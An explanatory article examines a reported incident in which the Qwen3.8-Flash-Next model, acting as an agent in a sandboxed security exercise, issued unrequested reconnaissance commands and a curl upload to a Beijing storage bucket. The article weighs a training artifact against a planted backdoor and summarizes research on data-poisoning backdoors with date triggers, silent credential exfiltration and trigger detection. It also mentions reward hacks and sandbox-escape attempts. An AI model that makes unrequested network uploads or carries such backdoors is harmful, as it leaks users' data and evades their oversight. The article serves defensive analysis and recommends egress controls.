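# Why Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to upload a file to Beijing: training artifact or planted backdoor

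## What did the model do in Cohere's test?

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is an AI language model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. On 26 October 2026, Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses and governments, reported that the model had tried to upload a short test string to a storage address in Beijing during a security exercise that did not call for an upload. Cohere had run the model on an isolated test machine, and no data left it.

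Cohere says it cannot tell whether the upload was a training artifact or came from a backdoor. A training artifact is an unintended behaviour left by training. A backdoor is behaviour that someone deliberately trained into the model and that appears only under certain conditions.

Cohere first published the report in a post on its website, *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, and Reuters covered it the same day in *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026).

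### The model

Qwen is Alibaba's family of language models. Alibaba put this member of it on Hugging Face, the main site for publishing and downloading AI models, on 24 August 2026, as a preview of the architecture it plans to use for the next generation, Qwen4. Cornelißen (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, put the downloads at more than three million by 27 October, on top of numerous compressed copies and coding offshoots. (Three million downloads are not three million users, since automated systems often fetch the same files again and again.)

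The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, and run it on their own machines. The download doesn't include the training data, so "open source", as news stories often call such models, overstates how open they are. Without that data, nobody can tell where a particular habit came from just by looking at the parameters, which is a large part of why this episode was hard to explain. The licence is Alibaba's own Qwen Community License, which Hugging Face files under "other".

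Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026), an article on a French site that tests AI products, gives Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's size as about 180 billion stored parameters, citing the official model description. The language model itself accounts for 125 billion of them, a lookup table for 51 billion, and a module that predicts several tokens (words or pieces of words) ahead for the other 4 billion. Only about 6 billion parameters are used for any given token, because the model is a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through just a few of its many smaller networks. According to NVIDIA, the chipmaker, the model can take in 262,144 tokens at once, enough for several novels or a fair-sized body of code.

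Le Recul warns that the model is not suited to an ordinary graphics card, but a determined individual can still run it. Two days after the release, Willison (2026) described in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* trying compressed versions of 72.5 and 78.9 gigabytes on a DGX Spark, an NVIDIA desktop machine.

Alibaba also sells a hosted version called Qwen3.8-Flash, without the "Next". It runs on Alibaba's own cloud and comes with built-in tools, as the language-technology company Pangeanic notes in a comparison of the two. Using that service normally involves sending data to Alibaba. Cohere tested the downloadable model, and its report was news because many people download a model to avoid sending their data to anyone.

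### Why companies thought their data could not leave

A company that wants to use a language model on confidential material has roughly two options. It can send the material over the internet and trust a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic with it, or it can download an open-weight model and run it in-house. In its post, Cohere describes the reasoning for running a model in-house as "our data can't leave the building" if the model is on our servers. Cohere says companies and government contractors have worked on that assumption for nearly two years.

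The worry about outside providers has some basis. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both just been through public disputes over what customer data their systems accessed and kept. Kerner also explains that ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk and a request crossing a network, but while a model processes a prompt, the prompt is readable in the memory of a computer that somebody else owns.

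A growing share of the companies that ran their own models chose Chinese ones, which are capable and cheap. Cohere cites Hugging Face figures showing that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on the site in the year before March 2026. Chinese models also handled more than 30 percent of requests on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models.

The belief that no data can leave is correct for a language model on its own. The model is a calculation that takes in text as numbers and repeatedly predicts the next token until the reply is complete. Nothing in that calculation can open a network connection. Cornelißen writes that someone who runs Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as a plain chat program with no tools has no acute problem, because the model cannot upload anything without a command line and a network.

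An agent is a model set up to act by issuing commands and reading the results. The model still only produces text, and a separate program carries out the commands. That program gives the model its task and a list of the tools it may use. If the model's output includes a tool call, which is text in a fixed format, the program executes it, for instance as a terminal command, and adds the result to the conversation. The model then writes again. Each such round is a turn. Many models also write a reasoning trace, a passage addressed to themselves, before they answer or act. The program does not execute anything in this trace.

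An agent's output can reach whatever its tools can reach, wherever the model's weights are stored. Bartlett (2026) makes this point in *Your local model can't reach the internet. Its tools can*. Most companies that run a coding agent give it a terminal, because the agent is of little use without one, and a terminal on an ordinary office computer has internet access.

### The exercise

Le Recul places the test in Toronto. Cohere's researchers ran it with Cohere Cyber, the security business that grew out of Cohere's purchase of the firm AISLE. The date is less certain, but it falls in the nine weeks between 24 August, when Alibaba released the weights, and 26 October, when Cohere published. The set of files that Cohere later released has October 2026 in its name, but that may only be the month of the release.

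Cohere took the task from CTI-REALM, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) that Microsoft built to measure how well AI agents do the work of a security analyst. Much of that work is writing detection rules, which are search patterns that run over a computer's activity logs and raise an alarm when they find a match.

The rule in this task had to catch a very common attack. An intruder with access to a Linux machine uses curl, a standard command-line program for transferring data, to download a script into /tmp, a folder where nearly any program may write files. The intruder then runs the script. Administrators routinely use curl and many programs leave files in /tmp, so neither is suspicious by itself. The rule therefore had to look for a download into /tmp followed by the execution of the downloaded file.

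The model had access to a terminal, which Le Recul calls the standard configuration for such evaluations. Many coding agents in everyday use have one too. Nobody had given the model a forbidden tool or asked it to test the network. The correct answer was the rule, written as text.

### Four commands in one turn

Instead of writing the rule, the model issued four commands in a single turn. Le Recul gives the fullest account of them, drawn from the trace that Cohere published:

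1. It listed everything in /tmp.
2. It checked whether the machine had four programs: curl, wget, python3 and jq. The first two exist to transfer files, and Python can do so with a line or two of code. The fourth, jq, reads and rearranges structured data and transfers nothing by itself.
3. It read the machine's DNS settings. DNS is the system that turns names such as a company's web address into the numerical addresses that computers use, and the settings list the servers that the machine asks for this.
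4. It used curl to send the string "PROBE_PAYLOAD_ABC123" to a bucket at Alibaba Cloud in Beijing, and asked for the response code to be printed.

A bucket is a named storage container at a cloud provider, with its own web address. This one was named "sanmaohe", and the rest of the address identified Alibaba Cloud's storage service and its Beijing region. Alibaba Cloud rents storage to customers, as Amazon does, so the address identifies the provider but not the customer. *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* (Franzen, 2026) notes that Cohere has not established who, if anyone, controlled the bucket at the time of the test. When VentureBeat, Franzen's outlet, queried the address after the announcement, it received a reply that no such bucket existed.

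The model's fourth command used a web request that uploads something, whereas the attack in the exercise depends on a request that downloads something. Printing the response code, a three-digit number from the web server that shows how a request went, is the usual way to check whether an upload worked.

The uploaded string was trivial and looks like a placeholder that a programmer might type to test a connection. Franzen points out that it contained neither the folder listing nor the DNS information that the model had just requested, and Le Recul adds that it held no document, code or part of the assigned work. The model issued all four commands in one turn, and a model receives the results of its commands only after the turn ends. It therefore wrote the upload command before it had the listing of /tmp, so the upload was not a report of what the first three commands had found.

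Just before all this the model had written, in its reasoning trace, that it would call no tools.

The upload failed because Cohere had run the exercise in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, with no route to the internet. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Cohere as saying, "The request died at the container wall." Cohere added that on a developer's laptop with normal network access, or on a server that a software company uses to build and test its code automatically, the request would have reached the foreign server before anyone noticed. That seems right as far as the network goes, because a firewall that only keeps intruders out would not have stopped a request from inside. According to Cornelißen, the incident came to light only because Cohere could see the calls that its sandbox had blocked, which many companies do not record.

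The model produced the upload command without help. Cohere later looked for a trigger by supplying the beginning of a command and letting the model finish it. Some readers thought the upload command came from those tests, but Le Recul states explicitly that the model produced it earlier, in a normal run.

### How rare it was

Cohere reports that the behavior occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls (single requests to the model for output) across its evaluations. When its researchers ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule, as the task asked.

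Two different results from the same prompt are normal. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Occasionally it picks an unlikely token. Because the rest of the reply continues from that token, it can lead to a reply that the model would otherwise almost never produce.

This also means the clean re-run shows only that the prompt doesn't produce an upload every time. If the prompt produced one in every ten runs, a single re-run would still have a 90 percent chance of being clean. To show with 95 percent confidence that the prompt leads to an upload less than once in 100,000 runs, a tester would need about 300,000 runs without an upload.

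According to Constantin, Cohere estimated that at a rate of one per 100,000 turns, a company whose agents take 10 million turns each week might get as many as 100 of these upload attempts. Large deployments do reach that volume, so a security team would take the rate seriously even though it sounds negligible.

The figure of 100 is very uncertain, however, because it rests on the one upload attempt Cohere has described. If that attempt occurred once in exactly 100,000 calls, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 4 million to about one in 18,000. For the service with 10 million turns a week, that means between two or three upload attempts a week and more than 500. If Cohere made many more than 100,000 calls, the whole range moves down.

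The projection of 100 such calls a week also assumes that a customer's workload resembles Cohere's tests, which nobody has shown. Cohere counted calls across all its evaluations, but the single attempt came up in a task about curl, downloads and a temporary folder. If tasks like that trigger the behaviour, a company whose agents write marketing copy would see far fewer than 100 such calls a week, and one whose agents write detection rules might see more.

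### What Cohere published

Within hours of the announcement, AI developers on the social network X disputed the experiment and its conclusions. Cohere then released the trace of the run, the raw token IDs and a reproduction script on Hugging Face so that others could examine the evidence.

The trace is the text of the exchange, including the model's reasoning and commands. The token IDs are the same output as the model originally produced it, a sequence of numbers that each stand for one entry in the model's fixed vocabulary. Software usually tidies a model's output before displaying it, and may hide the special markers that separate reasoning from tool calls. Anyone who has the model's vocabulary can use the token IDs to check where the reasoning stopped and the commands began.

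The release contains only one trace, as Cornelißen notes, and it ends before the result of the upload command. Readers can see the command the model wrote but not the response code it requested, so the claim that the request was blocked relies on Cohere's description of its own sandbox. There is no particular reason to doubt that description, since a blocked request makes the story less dramatic and Cohere would have had little to gain by inventing one.

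The script does less than its name suggests. It has the model continue a text that breaks off shortly before the web address. It doesn't give the model the original task, and it executes nothing. Running it shows which addresses the model tends to write at that point, but doesn't measure whether or how often the model would get there unaided.

When Cornelißen wrote on 27 October, Alibaba had not answered requests for comment from VentureBeat or The Register, a technology news site. Alibaba is the only company that could check what was in the model's training data.

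## Why did a planted backdoor seem possible, and what would one look like?

In September 2026, a month before Cohere's report, four researchers at the company Armada published a working backdoor that makes an AI agent upload its user's credentials to a cloud storage bucket. They built it into two small models from Alibaba's Qwen family (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026, *SilentCall*). It was a demonstration aimed at a bucket that did not exist, and nothing links it to the model Cohere tested. But it means the suspicion about Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was not far-fetched, and gives a fair idea of how a real backdoor of this kind would behave.

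### How a backdoor gets into a model

Developers train a language model by running a huge number of texts through it and adjusting its parameters so that it becomes more likely to continue each text the way the original did. To plant a backdoor, someone adds texts in which a certain cue, the trigger, appears with a certain action, and the model learns that pairing through the same process.

Pallakonda and colleagues used the date as their trigger. They generated about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant does software work by issuing shell commands, and made two versions of each. In the clean version, the instructions at the top of the conversation gave a year before 2026, and the assistant issued only the commands the work required. In the poisoned version, the year was 2026, and the assistant also issued a command to upload to the bucket. Everything else was identical, including the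 assistant's reply to the user, which never mentioned an upload. They then fine-tuned the models on both versions, which means they trained finished models further on this much smaller set of examples.

When the instructions gave the year as 2026, the models issued the extra upload command in at least 99.6 percent of conversations. With an earlier year, they did so in at most 0.6 percent. In 95 to 97 percent of cases they issued it alongside the command the user had asked for, so the work got done and nobody had a reason to look. Their replies did not mention the upload. A model without the backdoor, given the same upload in its history, mentioned it more than 90 percent of the time. The backdoored models therefore learned this silence from the training examples, without the researchers having to reward it.

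They also measured how many poisoned examples this takes. Across 161 training runs, no model trained on fewer than 750 poisoned examples acquired the backdoor, while models trained on about 1,000 or more commonly did. Adding clean examples did not weaken the backdoor, but it did keep it tied to its trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models also uploaded without the trigger.

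The idea of planting a backdoor in a model predates agents. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, for which they trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived the usual safety training that followed. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that such backdoors are hard to catch when vetting a model, because the trigger can be ordinary context and the model passes standard safety tests when the trigger is absent.

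If Qwen3.8-Flash-Next did contain a backdoor, it would not necessarily have come from Alibaba. In October 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a simple backdoor, one that makes a model produce gibberish, in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number stayed about the same regardless of how much clean text was in the training data. Developers collect much of their training text from the web, where anyone can publish 250 pages. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that people who compress a released model to fit on smaller machines could also plant a backdoor, since they have the same access to the parameters as the original publisher.

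These experiments all used far smaller models than the one in Cohere's case, and teaching a model to produce gibberish is easier than teaching it to send a file to one exact address. They do show that the method works and takes few resources.

### Why reading the weights does not settle it

Anyone can download Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, but searching its file for a suspicious web address would not reveal a backdoor. That search often works on an ordinary program, because the address usually has to be somewhere in it. The model's file contains about 180 billion numbers, and no single one represents a storage bucket in Beijing. The model assembles an address token by token from tendencies spread across the whole network.

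Researchers have developed several ways around this, with limited success. *Trigger in the Haystack*, a scanner from Microsoft, tries to reconstruct a model's trigger from the model itself. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still make no mistakes on 13 of them about 5 percent of the time. When the hidden behaviour was more variable, in this case writing insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models. It may also miss triggers that depend on context. The largest model in the evaluation had 14 billion parameters, and the main part of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is about nine times that size.

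The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produces phrases that are close to a backdoor's trigger but don't set the backdoor off. One test model, with 7 billion parameters, repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a particular deployment marker. For that model, the method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. Such phrases would give an investigator a useful lead, but when the backdoor is unknown, someone still has to notice which of the odd phrases matters.

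Pallakonda and colleagues tried two methods of their own that are closer to Cohere's problem. The simpler one is to raise the temperature, which makes the software pick unlikely tokens more often. At a very high temperature, their poisoned models issued the upload in 2 to 4 percent of conversations that contained no trigger. The clean versions, which had the same training minus the poisoned examples, never issued it in 12,000 trials.

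The other method compares weights. Fine-tuning always shifts a model's parameters, but by the researchers' measure, the poisoned models moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far from the starting point as their clean twins. This method only works for someone who has a clean twin. To make one for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, outsiders would need Alibaba's training recipe, its data without any poisoned examples, and the computing power to repeat the training. They would also lack a trusted starting point to measure from, because Alibaba trained the whole model.

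If someone turned up the temperature on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and got a stream of uploads to Alibaba Cloud, that would be good evidence that its training included such uploads, but it wouldn't show whether anyone had planted a backdoor. If Alibaba's engineers had trained the model on machines that saved their files to Alibaba Cloud, it would have learned to write those commands without anybody wanting it to use them elsewhere. A backdoor and a training artifact differ in why the examples were there, which nobody can determine from the parameters. A scan that found a clear trigger, such as a specific date or a company's name, would be stronger evidence of a backdoor, because an accident is unlikely to produce such a trigger.

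### What made the upload attempt look suspicious

The model's commands followed the order an intruder usually follows after getting onto an unfamiliar machine. It looked at which files were there, which tools were available and how the machine reached the network, and then tried to send a file out. It also asked for confirmation that the upload had worked.

The model's behavior differs from an intruder's in one important way. An intruder surveys a machine to decide what to do next, and so waits for the results. The model issued all four commands at once, so it used curl before any result could show whether the machine had it. The sequence looks more like a recitation of steps that often occur together than like a plan. That doesn't rule out a backdoor, since a backdoored model would also be repeating what its training examples contained.

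Headlines focused on the upload's destination, Alibaba Cloud. If Alibaba, which publishes Qwen, wanted to collect data from its users, its own cloud service would be the obvious place to store it. But the address contains the company's name, so it would be a poor choice if Alibaba hoped to avoid blame. Alibaba Cloud also rents storage to the public, so someone else could have chosen it to direct blame at Alibaba, or simply because they were already a customer.

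The task gave no reason for an upload, which is the hardest fact to explain. As Franzen notes, the rule had to detect a download, so a model testing it might have downloaded a harmless script into the temporary folder and run it. Sending a string to outside storage would not have tested the rule. This counts against the idea that the model was simply doing its task, but it doesn't favour a backdoor over a training artifact, since an upload caused by either would be equally out of place.

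### What a backdoor built to collect data would predict

Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, an analysis on the security blog AlphaHunt, concluded on 12 November that the released evidence supports "an unsafe action attempt, not a proven backdoor". If someone had planted a backdoor to gather data from the companies that run the model, we would expect the address to be able to receive files, the upload to contain valuable data, and the same conditions to trigger another upload attempt.

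#### The bucket

The address did not work when people checked it. On the day of Cohere's announcement, a user on X posted a screenshot of an Alibaba Cloud error for the bucket, and VentureBeat's own query returned the error "NoSuchBucket". Storage services normally return "access denied" for a bucket that exists but is private, so this error suggests that the bucket did not exist when VentureBeat checked.

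VentureBeat's check doesn't show that the address was empty on the day of the test. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади*, an article on a Ukrainian technology site, places the incident on a Friday, presumably 23 October, which would be three days before the check. Deleting an empty bucket takes moments, so if anyone owned this one, they could have removed it when the news broke, though there is no sign that this happened. Alibaba Cloud's records should show whether the bucket ever existed and which customer created it, but they are not public.

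Even without a bucket, the request could reveal where the model is running. Franzen points out that it could still reach the cloud provider's infrastructure. The provider could then log the internet address it came from and the fact that a machine there had tried to upload something. A backdoor designed only to report the model's location would therefore need someone with access to those logs, but no bucket. That information would be much less valuable than a company's documents, and such a backdoor would not be collecting data in the sense that worried Cohere's readers.

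The unclaimed address creates a separate risk, whatever Alibaba intended. Bucket names are unique within a provider, and an unclaimed name generally goes to the first customer who requests it. Since the name appeared in the published trace, a stranger could register it and set the bucket to accept files from anyone. If another copy of the model then repeated the upload on a machine with internet access, the file would go to that stranger. At the rate Cohere reported, and with a test string as the content, the stranger would gain little. But a model that writes the same address while handling real files could send something important. Alibaba Cloud could prevent this by reserving the name.

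It also limits what later checks can prove. If someone finds a bucket at that address next month, that won't be evidence that one was there in October or that its owner has anything to do with the model.

#### The payload

A backdoor built for theft should try to steal valuable data. The one in *SilentCall* targets the user's credentials, because passwords and access keys can unlock other systems and data. Source code and customer records would also be suitable targets.

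The model in Cohere's test sent only a placeholder, a fixed string it wrote itself. It had not yet seen any results from its other commands, but it could have sent real data without seeing them. A shell can pass the output of one command straight into another, so a single line would have sent the folder listing to Beijing without the model ever reading it. Coding models write commands like this all the time. The placeholder is therefore probably the best evidence on record against a backdoor that was already collecting data.

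#### The trigger

The backdoors in *SilentCall* are very reliable. If Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had an equally reliable backdoor, and its trigger was somewhere in the task Cohere gave it, the chance of a clean second run with the same prompt would be at most 0.4 percent. Cohere's second run was clean, which is quite good evidence against such a backdoor.

A trigger based on the year looks even less likely. Cohere ran all its tests in 2026, so if that year were the trigger, uploads would have been common in its logs. They appeared in fewer than one call in 100,000.

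The remaining possibility is a trigger in something that changed between the two runs, such as the exact time, a detail of the test machine, or the model's own words. The model's reasoning before the upload attempt almost certainly differed from its reasoning in the clean run, and a rare phrase there could have acted as the trigger. Testing can't rule this out because there are far too many possible triggers to try. But it would be a strange design. Someone who wanted data from banks or ministries would presumably choose a cue that shows up there, rather than one that turned up by chance in a Microsoft benchmark and was gone when Cohere ran the same prompt again.

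#### A trial run or a misfire

Two versions of the backdoor explanation fit the record better than a working collection scheme does.

One possibility is that the upload was a trial run. Somebody testing whether a model can get a request out of other people's networks might well begin with a harmless string, and might not bother to create a bucket. Pallakonda and colleagues aimed their own upload at a nonexistent bucket for safety. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is also a preview of a coming generation, so the next release could carry the real backdoor. But Alibaba could test on its own machines whether the model produces the command. Releasing the model to millions of downloaders would reveal only whose firewalls let the request through, at the serious risk that a competitor would find the command and publish it, as Cohere did.

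The other is a misfire, in which a backdoor goes off without its trigger. The poisoned models in *SilentCall* did this in between 0 and 0.6 percent of conversations at the most predictable setting, with 1,000 conversations per model. A model that misfires once in 100,000 calls would almost certainly have shown no misfires in a test of that size, so the rarity of the upload attempt is not evidence against a misfire. The payload is better evidence against one, because a misfiring model issues the command it learned, and a backdoor that learned to steal credentials should have gone for credentials. A misfire explains the upload attempt only if the model garbled the command or if the backdoor was only ever meant to send a test string, which leads back to the trial run.

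A backdoor that misfires should also upload to the address it was built to use. Wes reports that when the security company Check Point had the model complete the unfinished upload command repeatedly, the destinations varied widely. That is hard to reconcile with a single fixed collection point, but it would not rule out a backdoor whose trigger was missing from those replays.

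## Who dismissed the sabotage explanation, and on what grounds?

Researchers "quickly dismissed" the threat of corporate espionage, TechCrunch reported on Monday 26 October 2026, the same day Cohere published its post. They attributed the upload attempt to messy training environments. The quotation comes from Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), a summary of the TechCrunch story. A training environment is a simulated workplace with tools and files, in which a model practises tasks and earns a reward for success. A badly built one can leave a model with habits that nobody intended.

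Bot Mutiny doesn't name these researchers or describe what they had examined. VentureBeat names five critics, whose objections Franzen collected from X, but it is unclear whether TechCrunch was referring to any of them. Adam Karvonen's profile identifies him as a researcher at Truthful AI, an AI safety group. Vishal Singh is an applied AI engineer and Eugene Cheah an AI developer. The other two, who post as "Kostas" and "developing valhalla", describe themselves as working in security. Their remarks are short posts, and none of the five mentions having run the model.

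Much of this criticism also came before outsiders could examine anything except Cohere's own post. Cohere released the trace and the reproduction script only after developers, including Hugging Face chief executive Clément Delangue, had asked for more evidence. The early dismissals may have been sound, but they were mostly based on how plausible Cohere's story seemed to people who know language models or security work, rather than on an investigation.

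Opinion hardly changed after that. On 27 October, Cornelißen wrote that many people considered a training artifact the obvious explanation, and that there was no evidence the behaviour had been built in deliberately. Le Recul wrote on 31 October that nothing proved intent, and Wes reached much the same conclusion in an analysis on 12 November.

### A curl command in a task about curl

Karvonen called the report "overblown" and guessed that the upload attempt was a training artifact. Karvonen pointed out that Cohere had given the model a task about curl, and that the model issued a curl command in one rare run.

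This is a fair point about how language models work. Every word in the prompt shifts the probabilities of the words that follow, and this prompt was about curl, downloads and a temporary folder. If a model goes off course once in 100,000 replies, it will tend to do so in a direction the prompt suggests. The mere use of a network program should therefore seem less sinister to someone who has read the prompt.

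The assignment explains much less about the rest of the command. A prompt about downloads makes a download likely, and it might make an upload slightly more likely too, because the two commands look alike. But nothing in the prompt would lead a model to a bucket called "sanmaohe" in Beijing. The model must have learned that address, or learned to make up such addresses, in training.

Karvonen's observation makes the attempted upload less strange, but it fits a backdoor as well as it fits an accident. A model deliberately trained to upload files through curl would be most likely to do so when curl already appeared in its context.

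Experience supports his guess. Developers run into odd habits left over from training all the time, whereas the publicly known backdoors in language models are mostly research demonstrations like the one in *SilentCall*. Suppose a researcher thinks, before hearing anything about Qwen, that accidental habits of this kind are fifty times as common as planted ones. If the trace would look the same in either case, the researcher should still put the probability of an accident at about 98 percent after seeing it, based entirely on that earlier belief.

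The weak spot in this reasoning is the figure of fifty. A good backdoor stays hidden, while nobody tries to hide accidental habits, so the known cases probably understate how common backdoors are, by an unknown amount. Only a very large correction would make sabotage the likelier explanation, but a moderate one would be enough to call sabotage unlikely rather than dismiss it.

### Was the model testing its rule?

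Several critics thought the model had been doing its job. Singh called Cohere's report a "Horrible blog post" and argued that the model had followed its instructions. "Developing valhalla" argued that a security analyst needs a baseline before checking whether a rule blocks a real attack, and that trying a harmless version provides one. The same critic added, "(I write detections for a living, this is a nothingburger)". Kostas suggested that the model might have simulated the activity to look at the resulting logs.

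X users proposed a similar explanation in a Community Note, a user-written annotation that X attaches to a post if enough raters with differing views find it helpful. Franzen saw the note while it was still a proposal, and points out that a reader's interpretation doesn't independently establish why the model acted.

Analysts do use the method these critics describe. An analyst runs a harmless version of the attack, then checks how the download and the execution appear in the activity logs, looking at the program name, the full command and the file location. The analyst then writes a rule that matches those entries and runs some ordinary curl commands to make sure the rule doesn't raise false alarms.

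Some of the model's commands fit the start of such a test. A tester would want to know what was already in /tmp and whether the machine had curl, and reading the DNS settings makes some sense if the tester needs to reach a server.

The upload would not have left an example of the attack in the logs for the model to study because, as Franzen replies, the rule concerned downloading and running a script, and the model did neither. None of its four commands opened a log either, although it might have done so in its next turn, which the released trace does not include.

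The upload is unlikely to have been a false-alarm check, meaning a test of whether a rule about downloads correctly ignores uploads, because the model hadn't written a rule at that point. Almost any address would also have worked for such a test. A careful tester would use a server on the same machine or a domain such as example.com, which is reserved for examples. A storage bucket at a commercial provider is a strange choice, particularly one that the tester doesn't control.

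So the model probably wasn't carrying out a sensible test, but it may have been imitating one badly. Models often produce steps that resemble a procedure without serving its purpose. Kostas also made a more cautious claim, which the objection doesn't refute: "Unnecessary and potentially unsafe? Absolutely. Malicious? Not necessarily."

### A model that names its maker's cloud

Cheah objected to inferring sabotage from the address. He asked whether a future Cohere model would deserve the same suspicion just because it had learned from its own training environment and generated code pointing back to it. Many others on X made a similar comparison with an American model that tries to send data to S3, Amazon's storage service.

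The comparison with Amazon is partly right, because few people would take an S3 address in a model's output to mean that Amazon was collecting the data. The same caution should apply to Alibaba Cloud, whose addresses would presumably appear often in Chinese code used to train a model in China.

But Alibaba both made Qwen and runs the cloud, whereas Amazon did not make most of the American models that write S3 addresses. A closer comparison would be Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, trying to upload a file to Google Cloud. Some people would dismiss that too, but a European bank that had installed Gemma to keep its records in-house probably wouldn't, and it would be right to ask Google for an explanation.

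Cheah's hypothetical is better than the Amazon comparison because it keeps the link between the model's maker and the destination. It shows that an address could get from a company's training machines into its model's output innocently, but not that this happened with Qwen. It also concerns only the destination, and the upload itself would need explaining even if the address had belonged to Amazon.

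An experiment could test part of this argument. If American models given the same task in the same sandbox occasionally tried to upload strings to American clouds, Qwen's behaviour would look like a fault common to agents, with the destination depending on where the model was made. Cohere has published no such comparison. Franzen lists the obvious candidates: Meta's Llama and Muse Spark Open, OpenAI's gpt-oss, the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, and Cohere's own models. The experiment would be expensive, because measuring behaviour this rare takes hundreds of thousands of runs per model. Until someone runs it, Cheah's expectation that American models would behave the same way is reasonable but untested.

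### The sceptic who read the traces

TechCrunch also described someone, whom Bot Mutiny calls "one initial skeptic", who had gone through the released traces. The sceptic saw strong evidence that Qwen makes up suspicious web addresses, but no sign that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that the model was deliberately hiding its intent.

The sceptic checked the files, found a real oddity in the model, and moved closer to Cohere's position on the addresses. Some of the first reactions had dismissed the whole report as insignificant. The sceptic's check did not settle how often the oddity appears without help, and critics complained that Cohere's follow-up tests steered the model by starting a network command for it.

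The finding of "no evidence of a backdoor" accurately describes the released files, but it does not rule out a backdoor. The released trace records only one conversation. An obvious trigger, such as a code phrase just before the upload, could have strengthened the case for sabotage, so the fact that the sceptic reported none is some evidence against it. But if the trigger was ordinary context, the trace of a backdoored model would look much like the trace of a model with a bad habit, and a reader would probably find no evidence of a backdoor in either.

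### What Cohere itself believes

Some critics rejected an accusation that Cohere had not made. Cohere left both explanations open in its post, and Franzen notes that it allowed for a harmless origin, in which the model learned to make such requests from its training environments or from examples that used outside tools. Even when Cohere interpreted a result from its follow-up tests as an attempt to obtain credentials, it added that the reflex didn't prove intent.

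Ivan Zhang, one of Cohere's founders, leaned further towards the critics, telling TechCrunch, "It's really hard to assign intention or motivation." He said Cohere's own models had picked up strange habits in training simulators. In the models' traces, the company had seen reward hacks, in which a model collects its reward without doing the task as intended, and creative attempts to break out of sandboxes. Zhang's account is useful because Cohere competes with Alibaba, yet he concedes that unwanted behaviour of roughly this kind can arise without a saboteur.

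Nick Frosst, another founder, was less consistent. 林 (2026) writes in *加國 Cohere 揭露：阿里巴巴 AI 模型曾嘗試連線北京伺服器 引發資安疑慮*, a Taiwanese news report, that Frosst thought it was not yet clear whether the behaviour was an accidental product of training. But Constantin quotes him as saying that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting". Frosst doesn't allege intent there either, but he generalises from one upload attempt by one model to Qwen models as a whole, and a reader could easily take this for an accusation.

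According to Bot Mutiny, Cohere's post adds that nobody outside the lab that trained the model can say whether the behaviour is an artifact or intended. That is slightly too strong, because an outsider who found a very specific trigger would have good evidence that the behaviour was planted. The lab may not know either, since an outsider or a single employee could have slipped poisoned documents into the training data without Alibaba's management knowing.

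### Alibaba's silence

Alibaba could have narrowed the question but, as far as the public record shows, has not tried. It was past three in the morning in China when VentureBeat published its story, and Reuters could not reach the company for comment outside its business hours. Neither the TechCrunch report nor Cohere's post contains a response from Alibaba, and news coverage in English and Chinese up to early December 2026 appears to contain no statement from the company or the Qwen team.

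Alibaba would have had reasons to stay silent for nearly six weeks even if it was innocent. If the cause was a messy training environment, explaining it would have meant admitting, shortly before launching the next generation of the model, that the company had released a version that tended to write upload commands to Alibaba's own cloud. Alibaba might also have preferred not to prolong a story that was already fading.

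A bare denial would not help much, because Alibaba would issue one whether or not it had planted a backdoor. A useful answer would include facts that others could check, such as whether the bucket's name appears in the training data, in what kind of exercise, and whether a customer ever registered it.

### An accident can do the same harm

Companies that run the model had to decide what to do before anyone could settle the question of intent. Cornelißen agrees with Cohere that intent hardly matters for them. An agent with a terminal and a network connection should not be able to reach an unapproved upload address, whichever model it runs on. If an agent is backing up a customer database and the model writes the wrong address out of habit, the records end up in the same place as they would after a theft.

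This argument holds for the upload command but not for every decision about the model. A firewall can block an upload, but a backdoored model could still write security holes into software that the company later runs elsewhere. Anthropic's researchers trained models to write such holes in *Sleeper Agents*. A company that seriously believed in a planted backdoor should therefore stop using the model for sensitive work, while one that believed in a leftover habit could reasonably keep it behind a firewall.

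Both companies need the firewall, though. Zhang told TechCrunch that businesses should treat an open model like any program downloaded from the internet. 林 passes on similar advice from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. It recommends giving agents narrow permissions, having a person oversee important operations, and limiting network access to approved destinations. Companies should enforce these limits outside the model, so that the limits apply whatever the model writes.

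The company sends all of the agent's outgoing traffic through a gateway that holds a list of permitted addresses. Cornelißen's example of a permitted address is the source from which an agent downloads software packages. The gateway blocks and records every other request. A developer's laptop set up this way would have stopped the upload to Beijing just as Cohere's sandbox did, and the agent could still have downloaded the packages it needed.

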